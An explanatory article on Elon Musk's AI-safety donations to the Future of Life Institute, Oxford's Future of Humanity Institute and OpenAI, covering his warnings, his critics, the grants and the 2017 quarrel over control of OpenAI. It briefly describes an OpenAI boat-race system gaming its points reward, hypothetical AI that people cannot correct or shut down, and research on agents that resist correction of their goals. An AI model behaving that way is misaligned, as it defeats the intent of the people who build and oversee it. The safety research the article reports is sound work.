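# Elon Musk's donations to AI safety: the Future of Life Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI

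## What did Elon Musk say about the dangers of AI up to 2022, and who disputed it?

Elon Musk runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Between 2015 and 2020 his money went to three organisations that worked on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2015 he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit founded in 2014, for research grants. In July 2015 FLI passed part of that money, with funds from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research institute at Oxford University. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) puts this grant, which Oxford shared with Cambridge, at £1 million. Bostrom's *IEET Fellows and Affiliate Scholars Receive AI Safety Grants* (2015) puts it at $1.5 million, roughly the same sum at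 that summer's exchange rate. The largest gift went to OpenAI, the AI laboratory that Musk co-founded in late 2015. He gave it at least $38 million, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026).

Musk began warning the public about AI in 2014. He was not an AI researcher, but he was already famous for Tesla and SpaceX, had a large audience, and owned small stakes in two AI companies.

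### The worry

A computer system that learns from rewards can earn the reward in a way its builders did not want. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a harmless case. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and encouraged it to win as many points as it could. The system won points while spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* reports Musk's own example, a program that is assigned to get rid of spam email and concludes that the best way is to get rid of humans.

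Some people fear that the same kind of mistake could happen with a far more powerful system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and "superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds them. Such a system might pursue a badly chosen goal very effectively, and people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. It could do harm without malice or consciousness. Those who take this possibility seriously call it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

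AI safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and on preventing serious harm from them. Daniel Dewey, who oversaw the FLI grants, compared AI research to work at a nuclear power plant, where one engineer works on the reactor's efficiency and a safety engineer makes sure it does not blow up (interview in Vanian, 2015, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*).

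### How Musk came to the subject

In 2012 Musk met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, a London company trying to build AGI. When Hassabis later visited SpaceX, Musk told him over lunch that a colony on Mars could preserve humanity if disaster struck the Earth. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Hassabis replied that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars. Musk had not thought of that. According to *The control key* (2023), he sat silent for almost a minute and soon afterwards invested $5 million in DeepMind "as a way to monitor what it was doing".

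Musk himself gave the same reason in a CNBC interview on 17 June 2014. He said he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on" and was not after a return (quoted in Weiss, 2014, *Elon Musk*). His stake in DeepMind gave him little power. When he learned at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy the company, he urged Hassabis to refuse. He told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", according to the biographer Walter Isaacson (cited in Fortune, 2023). Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, was an old friend at whose house Musk often stayed. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 anyway, and Musk made a profit on his shares.

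Musk and Page had been arguing about AI for some time. Page held that if machines one day surpassed people, that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk answered that human consciousness was precious and that people should not let it die out. At a birthday party in California's Napa Valley, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours his own species over digital forms of life. *The control key* places the quarrel at Musk's 2013 party, before the sale of DeepMind. Metz, Weise and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, place it in July 2015, a few months before OpenAI began. Musk and Page may well have had the argument more than once.

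The date matters because Musk later testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that the laboratory exists because Page called him a specieist. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he also testified that Page, when asked about AI wiping out all humans, had answered that this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk had an interest in winning the case, but a milder version of the account has other support. In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads FLI, recalls Page arguing that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, a phrase that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* also quotes. Tegmark received money from Musk, so he is not a wholly detached witness, but his account and those of the party guests agree on what Page believed.

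In 2014 Musk read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that year, about how machines might overtake people in intelligence and what could go wrong. He also joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, several months before he spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that October, according to CSER.

### The warnings, 2014 to 2018

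Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in early August 2014 and added that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces a second post, in which he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.

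An audience member at MIT asked Musk for his thoughts on AI in October 2014. Musk guessed that it was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. He compared AI developers to the man in stories who is sure he can control a demon. "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," he said, according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*.

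In January 2015 Musk signed an open letter that called for more research on robust and beneficial AI. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists more than 70 early signatories, including the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, Microsoft's research director Eric Horvitz and all three founders of DeepMind. Musk gave the letter as his reason for donating $10 million. Leading researchers were saying that AI safety mattered, he said in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, and "I agree with them". In July 2015 he signed a second open letter, which called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. He testified in 2026 that he had taken his fears about AI to President Obama in 2015, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

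Musk made his fullest public argument on 15 July 2017, at a meeting of US state governors. "AI is a fundamental existential risk for human civilization," he said, according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*. He argued that car accidents, faulty drugs and plane crashes had harmed some people but never society as a whole, so governments could regulate those industries in the usual way, after years of accidents and public outcry. He said AI needed earlier regulation because "by the time we are reactive with AI regulation it is too late."

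He also argued that companies would not slow down by themselves. A company that declined to build AI while its competitor built it would lose, and its shareholders would ask why it was not moving faster, so each company had a reason to race even if all of them would prefer to be careful. In his view, only a regulator with authority over every team could make them all pause until it was satisfied that it was safe to continue.

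On 11 March 2018, at the South by Southwest (SXSW) festival in Texas, Musk dropped the "potentially" he had used in 2014. "AI is far more dangerous than nukes," he said, and he asked for a public body with "insight and oversight", IBTimes India reports. Unlike in his shorter remarks, he distinguished narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, from digital superintelligence. He said narrow AI could put people out of work or improve weapons, but the danger to the species came from digital superintelligence. "Narrow AI is not a species-level risk," Syrmopoulos quotes him as saying in *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*.

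A month later, in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Musk warned that whoever developed superintelligence might use it to rule everyone else as "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape" (quoted in Ducharme, 2018, *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*).

These statements contain three claims, and a person could accept one and reject the others. Musk was most consistent in claiming that AI threatens human existence. He said so in nearly every statement from 2014 to 2018, with growing confidence. At MIT he leaned towards early regulation, and by 2017 he firmly demanded it, even though he told the SXSW audience that he did not normally favour regulation.

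There is less public evidence that Musk believed no single company should control AGI. The evidence from before 2018 is mostly private conversations about Google and Page that others reported later. *Book review*, a discussion of a 2026 history of DeepMind, raises the question of whether some of his concern was specific to Google. The question is reasonable because Metz, Weise and colleagues report that in late 2017 Musk tried to take control of OpenAI himself and turn it into a commercial operation tied to Tesla.

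### Critics and replies

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, tried privately to change Musk's mind. On 19 November 2014 he invited Musk to dinner in Palo Alto with two of Facebook's leading AI researchers. Musk was not persuaded. One of the researchers, Yann LeCun, told Metz that Musk said at the dinner, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later Musk telephoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

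The disagreement became public in July 2017, days after the governors' meeting. In a live video, Zuckerberg said that he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called their attitude "pretty irresponsible", according to Fortune (2017). He argued that panic so early in the technology's development could deprive people of its benefits, such as safer cars and better health care. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about it and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". Musk's reply did not address the benefits, and Zuckerberg responded by mentioning a prize that a Facebook AI paper had just won.

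Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, made a more technical objection in early 2015. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he saw no realistic path from existing software to machines that turn evil. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation systems had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. He worried more about jobs, and did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars: it might be a pressing issue in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it now.

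Ng's argument is strong against any claim that disaster was close. It is weaker against safety research, because FLI's grants went to researchers who thought they did know how to start. It also rests on a guess about how long AGI would take. According to *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, LeCun also thought human-level AI was not near, but he agreed with Musk that important issues would arise once it was.

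Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said in March 2018 that those who took Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the idea of worrying already about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". AI scientists' signatures on the January 2015 letter are some evidence against this, but the letter asked for research, and a scientist could sign it without thinking that AI was likely to kill anyone.

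Ryan Calo, who studied robotics policy at the University of Washington, thought Musk was overlooking harm from his own products. In Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*, he said it was interesting to hear Musk talk about AI killing people when a person had died in a self-driving car Musk had built. On a Tesla earnings call in 2018, Musk responded to coverage of such crashes by saying that journalists should pay attention to the deaths the technology could prevent. Zuckerberg had used much the same argument against him.

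Musk replied to the experts in general at SXSW that their "batting average is quite weak", citing the board game Go. Most researchers had expected a machine to need another ten years to beat the best players, and LeCun had called such a machine unlikely two weeks before DeepMind revealed one in January 2016. The example is a fair reply to anyone who was confident that progress would be slow, but it has no bearing on whether a more capable system would turn against people, which the critics also doubted.

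### What Musk predicted about timing

In November 2014, Musk wrote in a comment on the website Edge that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was within five years, or "10 years at most". He added that he was not crying wolf, and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast the field was moving. The comment soon disappeared from the site. Readers of *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a forum discussion that preserves the text, suspected a hoax until one of them found a press report that it was genuine.

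The five years ended in November 2019 and the ten in November 2024, without a disaster of the kind Musk had in mind. His warning could still have been right, since a risk can be real without coming to pass, but a reader in 2014 would have expected more than what happened. He was also too early about his own industry. At SXSW he predicted that self-driving cars would be on the road by the next year (Lepitak, 2018, *Elon Musk says AI threat greater than nuclear warheads*), but Tesla sold no car in 2019 that could drive unsupervised.

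Musk judged the pace of AI progress better than those who spoke of centuries. In August 2022, less than eight years after the Edge comment, OpenAI staff showed Bill Gates a language model, GPT-4, that answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on an advanced biology test. Gates had doubted that such models could do this. Musk also made a new prediction that year, saying he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029.

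## What did the $10 million for the Future of Life Institute pay for, at Oxford and elsewhere?

Musk's pledge came out of a three-day conference on the future of AI, to which FLI brought 79 people in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and FLI, paid for the whole meeting, according to the Future of Life Institute's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015). The meeting led to the open letter that Musk signed and to a document setting out research priorities. Musk had announced his pledge by 15 January, according to Siegel's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). Volunteers did almost all of FLI's work at the time.

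### From the pledge to 37 grants

FLI soon published a request for research proposals, offering $6 million of Musk's money as project grants for individuals and small teams and centre grants for new centres on policy and forecasting. Nearly 300 applicants asked for $105 million. Expert reviewers cut the field in a first round, and a panel met in late June to choose among the full proposals. On 1 July FLI named 37 winners, about one applicant in eight. The awards covered less than 7% of the money requested.

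Open Philanthropy became a funder partway through. Its staff read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now head of the AI company Anthropic, and concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million more, and Open Philanthropy eventually gave $1,186,000, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). (GiveWell is the charity evaluator whose staff then ran Open Philanthropy.) Amodei also sat on the review panel, where he argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants that Open Philanthropy thinks they probably wouldn't have received without him.

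### The terms of the gift

Musk's contribution to this round could not exceed $6 million, and FLI had to spend it at $2 million a year for three years. This made short projects awkward to fund. Suppose FLI had chosen three-year projects costing $1.5 million a year and filled the rest of the first year with $500,000 of one-year projects. It would then have had no project for the remaining $500,000 in each of the next two years, so $1 million of the $6 million would have gone unused.

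Open Philanthropy's money could pay for short projects without this problem. Its staff also asked some applicants to spread one or two years of work over a longer period, and many agreed. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, helped rework about ten budgets. After the awards, the yearly limit still made it harder for researchers to plan their work and hire people, because FLI had to issue each long grant as a series of one-year grants.

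FLI also set a 15% limit on overhead, the charge for buildings and administration that universities normally add to a research grant. Some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate the limit with their universities. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Twelve of the 37 awards were for less than that, including three between $98,400 and $99,750.

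Small grants allowed FLI to fund more people, but they also made applying less worthwhile. Several applicants told GiveWell that they were thinking of withdrawing. GiveWell suspected that the pressure on budgets had driven away some strong proposals from leading institutions, and that this was partly why the winners included little work on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks. That project, by Fuxin Li at the Georgia Institute of Technology, received $121,642 to study how to predict when such a network will be wrong.

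### Adding up the money

FLI has published several totals for the first round. It announced about $7 million in July 2015 and gave $7.1 million in that year's annual report, though the individual awards listed there add up to $6.70 million. *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, an archive page on FLI's site, gives $6.5 million. Musk and Open Philanthropy together had provided $7.19 million. FLI does not explain the differences. Some may arise because FLI paid the grants in yearly instalments and continued to pay only the projects that were going well.

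That left $4 million of the pledge, which FLI planned to spend on whichever areas looked most promising. In July 2018 it awarded $2 million to ten projects on AGI. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) describes both rounds as part of Musk's original $10 million. Competition was even stiffer than in the first round, with 181 teams asking for $47 million (FLI, *Making a Difference*, 2018). The two rounds account for $8 million of Musk's money. FLI's announcements of them do not show what happened to the last $2 million, or whether Musk paid it.

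The donation is hard to check because of the route the money took. FLI thanked the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for managing the donor-advised fund behind its grants. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, which owns the money while the donor advises where it goes. *All the causes Elon Musk's foundation has donated money to since 2002* (Coren, 2020) explains that payments from such a fund can be anonymous. Musk's own charity, the Musk Foundation, had only $57,000 left in 2015, so it was not holding the $10 million.

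The Musk Foundation later gave FLI $4 million, in 2021, according to *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022), which drew on a tax filing. Alexander does not mention whether any of this completed the 2015 pledge. The foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the second half of 2020 lists no grant to FLI. For 2022, FLI declared that it had received no gift above €20,000, according to its entry in the German Bundestag's lobbying register, *Future of Life Institute* (2023).

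In March 2023, after FLI's letter asking for a pause in AI development, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* called the Musk Foundation "a major donor". That description fitted the years up to 2021 better than the year before the article appeared. The programmer Vitalik Buterin also made a large gift in 2021, and he is now FLI's largest donor "by far", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than four times Musk's whole pledge. It now refuses money from any company trying to build AGI and gives Musk's SpaceXAI as an example.

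### What the researchers worked on

Musk mainly feared superintelligence, but only two of the 37 project titles in the first round contain the word. Other grants went to Heather Roff at the University of Denver for work on human control of weapons ($136,918), Michael Webb at Stanford for a study of AI and the economy ($76,318), and Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan for work on threats to the financial system ($200,000). GiveWell welcomed this breadth because it thought nobody could yet know which lines of research would matter once AI became powerful.

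The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley for work on value alignment, which means giving an AI system goals that match what people want. In one approach, the system learns those goals by watching people, so its builders do not have to write down a goal that may turn out to be wrong, as the points target did in OpenAI's boat race.

Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to work on a problem with this approach. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best way to get what they want. If a student put off an essay, a system built on that assumption could infer that the student did not want to write it. Evans proposed methods that allow for procrastination, impulsiveness and poor planning. He planned to test them on real choices and compare the results with what people said they preferred.

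Paul Christiano, also at Berkeley, received $50,000. An AI system that needs a person to approve every decision is fairly safe but slow, while one that acts without approval may pursue a mistaken goal. Christiano proposed that a system do what it predicts a human operator would have done if asked. This would save the operator's time, but a wrong prediction could cause harm.

Evans received $225,000 in the 2018 round to study a later idea of Christiano's, in which a person supervises an AI system with help from the system's previous version. The person can hand parts of a problem to that version, so the two together should be slower but more capable than the system they supervise. They can then train a better version, and the process repeats. AI systems were not yet good enough to test this directly, so Evans planned to use people in their place. He wanted to find out whether hard reasoning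 can be broken into many small tasks that different people do almost independently.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, received $250,000. Benja Fallenstein's team there studied "corrigible" agents, meaning AI systems that let their programmers correct them. An agent has an incentive to resist a correction that changes its goal, because it would then stop pursuing the original one. The team planned to build simplified models of an agent without this incentive.

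MIRI also housed AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project on when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow. AI Impacts received $49,310. With another $8,700 from FHI, this was enough to pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, according to Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*. The project compared the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers and collected cases of sudden progress in other technologies, to judge whether AI might also advance in jumps.

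Two of the 2018 grants dealt with the race between companies that Musk had described to the state governors a year earlier. The Anh Han at Teesside University received $224,747 to model such a race with evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies spread when many players compete. Han wanted to know which rewards and penalties would keep the players to a safety agreement without slowing development more than necessary. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, received $276,000 for a program on the governance of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* lists the program's four subjects: AI policy in China, relations between governments and AI companies, ways to verify international agreements, and the features of AI systems that might affect how states act.

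### The Oxford-Cambridge centre

The largest award in the first round, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom's Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which FHI shared with CSER at Cambridge. This was over a fifth of the round and more than four times the next-largest award. Oxford University mentioned no separate gift from Musk to FHI. If Musk funded the same share of the centre's award as of the whole round, he contributed about $1.25 million of it.

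Bostrom saw danger both from "bad actors", such as irresponsible governments, and from the technology itself. In the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, he said the centre would study the long-term effects of AI, the strategic consequences of systems that exceed human abilities, and policies that could reduce the risk. Oxford expected the grant to make FHI the largest institute in the world working on the prospect of smarter-than-human AI.

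Three more awards went to researchers based in Oxford. One was Evans's. Michael Wooldridge received $125,000 to work towards a code of ethics for AI research, and Owen Cotton-Barratt received $119,670 to identify which safety projects most deserved money. With the joint centre, the Oxford awards came to nearly $2 million of the $6.7 million.

FHI had close ties to the people running the competition. Daniel Dewey, who administered it for FLI, was a research fellow at FHI. Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision to add money, was a research associate there. GiveWell disclosed both connections. In 2015 so few people worked on AI safety that FLI would have struggled to find knowledgeable organisers without such ties. GiveWell thought the panel had favoured neither established safety groups nor mainstream academics, but it was not a neutral judge, because its staff had helped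 with the selection.

Open Philanthropy published no verdict on the centre in its later review, where it left out most project names to protect the projects' reputations. FHI lasted nine years after the award. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and closed it in April 2024.

### What the grants achieved

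Open Philanthropy reviewed the first round after a year and a half, when many of the projects had about another year and a half to run. By then Dewey had joined Open Philanthropy, so he was assessing a program he had helped run. FLI's staff also read the review before publication. Both probably made the review kinder, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise.

FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by the researchers and 87 workshops that they had organised or attended. The program therefore exposed many academics to the subject, but these figures don't measure whether the papers solved anything, and attending a workshop is not much of an achievement.

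Dewey thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. He thought nine others were good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and that they would probably not have happened without the program. He was less impressed by six policy and strategy projects, which Open Philanthropy would not have wanted to fund directly and some of which would probably have happened anyway. Eight more grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money, who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. Two grants went to the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer program, which Open Philanthropy also came to support separately. At least eight of the 37 projects fall outside all these groups. Dewey had not studied any project in depth and held most of these opinions with low confidence.

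Open Philanthropy also looked at what its own $1.186 million had added. About eight projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. After a year, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This suggests that FLI could have spent more money in 2015 without a sharp drop in quality.

The review's main concern was that some researchers had applied the AI safety label to work they would have done anyway. The small size of the grants made this more likely. Many three-year projects cost only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect to pay for one graduate student. A professor who cannot hire anyone new with a grant is likely to spend it on work already under way.

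The program also had some effects outside the projects it funded. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher, held a workshop with its support at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016, and Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped to build the field. Russell persuaded the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, to include similar language about safety in one of its own calls for research. But the foundation had contacted him partly because of the open letter, so this might have happened without Musk's money. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether the program had encouraged DARPA, the US military research agency, to fund work on AI systems that explain their decisions, but had no evidence of a link.

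FLI calls the program the world's first academic grant program in AI safety, and GiveWell described the RFP as the first formal one in the field. The field itself predated Musk's gift. MIRI and FHI already existed, Bostrom had published his book, and leading researchers had signed the open letter before Musk offered the money, but there had been no competition inviting ordinary university researchers to join in.

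Open Philanthropy thought its own contribution had made little difference to the program's wider effects, because FLI would have gone ahead without it. Musk's gift made a large difference, because it was the only other money in the round. Someone else would probably have paid for a similar competition eventually, since Open Philanthropy had named AI risk as a priority by March 2015 and was looking for projects to support. Musk's gift most likely brought university researchers into the subject a few years earlier.

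## How much did Musk give OpenAI, and on what terms?

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, almost four times what he had pledged to FLI. FLI passed his money to outside researchers who studied how to make AI safe, while OpenAI spent what he gave it on building AI. Musk later sued OpenAI over the terms of his gifts, and the lawsuit revealed far more about them than FLI has published about his donation.

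### Why the founders wanted another laboratory

Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe; and Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher at Google. After months of discussion they had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI, according to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in California who heard Musk's lawsuit. Google already owned DeepMind, and Musk had quarrelled with Page over whether it mattered if machines replaced people. The founders agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that a foundation would own the technology.

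They made OpenAI a nonprofit so that it would not have to earn money for shareholders. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in their announcement, OpenAI (2015), that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach. When it did, they wrote, the world would need a leading institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

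OpenAI did not promise to publish everything. At its launch, it called on its website for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The word "safely" is missing from the version now on the site. OpenAI's founding certificate committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", according to a motion its lawyers filed in the lawsuit (OpenAI, 2025). In 2020 OpenAI replaced the commitment to seek to open source technology with one to seek to distribute it.

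### Would an open laboratory make AI safer?

Musk told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that the best defence against misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". He argued that if everyone had such power, no small group could use it to dominate the rest. Bostrom quoted the remark in a paper on openness, and Toph's Notes includes a copy of the passage.

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander objected that this depends on how quickly AI improves. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he accepted that openness makes most sense if progress is gradual, because the main worry is then who controls the systems. But AI might instead improve suddenly, in a "hard takeoff". His example was a system that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by 1 February. The first such system would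 have no equals to keep it in check, and publishing the research would only let more people, including careless ones, try to build it first.

Sutskever answered this argument in an email to the other founders in January 2016. He conceded that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", as quoted in Willison (2024). He added that sharing was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". The exchange later weakened Musk's complaint that OpenAI had stopped being open.

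In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good. Openness about source code and science could make the competition closer, according to the abstract quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016). A developer with a long lead has time to stop and test its system, but one with a rival close behind may be overtaken if it does.

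This objection applied to OpenAI's existence as well as to its publishing. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from the period, argues that however dangerous DeepMind was alone, a credible competitor made it more dangerous. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, reported in *Clopen AI* (2016) that the safety community was divided, and thought many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI.

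The case for a counterweight to Google is good if the main danger is that one company will own AGI. It is much weaker if the main danger is a system that nobody can control, because a second laboratory could also build one. Musk feared both, but he also wanted OpenAI to move fast. In February 2016 he told his co-founders that it needed a significant result within six to nine months and "a high sense of urgency". In July 2017, while OpenAI was trying to catch up with Google, he warned the state governors about companies racing each other.

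OpenAI did some safety research, including the boat-race experiment, but most of its plans were not for safety research. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what it needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best AI results every year, a computing cluster of 5,000 graphics chips instead of 600, more staff, and an overwhelming hardware advantage. Musk gave the money partly for safety reasons, but it mostly paid for AI development, so it counts as a safety donation only for those who accept the argument about Google.

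### The sums and their route

Gonzalez Rogers put Musk's gifts at approximately $38 million. She described $5 million a quarter "from 2016 to 2017" and $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. Subtracting the rent from the total leaves $25.3 million, or about five quarterly payments, so Musk cannot have paid in all eight quarters of 2016 and 2017. This is consistent with OpenAI's motion, in which the company said he halted the quarterly payments in August 2017.

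Musk had earlier given higher figures. In March 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had donated about $100 million, and two months later he told CNBC it was about $50 million. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* gives the total as $44 million, without explaining the figure. The court's total is the most reliable because it is based on payment records and neither side disputed it.

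Musk provided 29% of the about $133.2 million in charitable gifts that OpenAI received between 2016 and 2020. At the launch, he and eight other funders announced commitments of $1 billion, though they expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. The gifts through 2020 came to 13% of the $1 billion.

Musk's money reached OpenAI through other charities. At first OpenAI did not have the tax status that makes gifts deductible, so he gave to its fiscal sponsor, YC.org, a nonprofit linked to Y Combinator, and YC.org passed the money on. Once OpenAI had the status, he gave through donor-advised funds (DAFs), like the one behind FLI's grants, at the investment companies Vanguard and Fidelity. Nobody in the lawsuit found a case where YC.org or a DAF failed to forward his money.

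### The quarrel over control in 2017

By mid-2017 the founders thought that donations would not pay for AGI. Sutskever believed that AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, but even a small part of that was more than OpenAI had raised. On 13 July, after a meeting with Musk, Brockman reported that Musk considered a nonprofit "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now". Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. Musk had doubted the structure before the launch, when he suggested to Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI published these messages in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). It chose them to help its case, but they are Musk's and his colleagues' own words.

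On 11 August an OpenAI system beat leading human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. The founders then negotiated over a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, who acted as go-between, reported that Musk was fairly firm about owning 50 to 60% of it. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. Under his plan, he would appoint four directors and his co-founders would hold three seats. If the board grew to 16, his share of the votes would fall to 25%, which he called his minimum comfort level. His wealth manager registered a company for the purpose on 15 September.

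Brockman and Sutskever backed out five days later. They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even though he had said he did not want it. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that Musk himself feared Hassabis might create one. They also admitted that the prospect of financial gain had stopped them from raising the problem earlier.

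Musk replied nine minutes later that his colleagues could either leave and start something themselves or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" giving them free money for a start-up. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance through Zilis.

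Brockman's private notes, which came out in the lawsuit, show that he was less committed than this. During the negotiations in September he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Sutskever had talked to Musk about raising more donations, he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a company with a social purpose). He thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. Days later he wrote that it would be nice to make "the billions".

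Both sides therefore have good evidence. Musk was willing to turn OpenAI into a company when he expected to control it, so he was not defending the nonprofit on principle. But after those talks failed, he made his position clear, and his colleagues reassured him while at least one of them hoped for something else.

### Musk's departure and the for-profit arm

In January 2018 Musk told his colleagues that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He proposed attaching it to Tesla, whose business would fund it. According to OpenAI, this would have meant an immediate budget of $1 billion, but its staff did not want to work for Tesla. Musk resigned from the board in February. He agreed to keep donating, and after leaving he paid just under $10 million more in rent, about a quarter of everything he gave.

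Altman sent Musk the proposed terms of a for-profit arm in August 2018 and received no answer. That December, Musk wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited return and was supposed to put the nonprofit's mission first. Musk asked Altman to say explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the subsidiary. OpenAI says it offered him shares several times and he declined.

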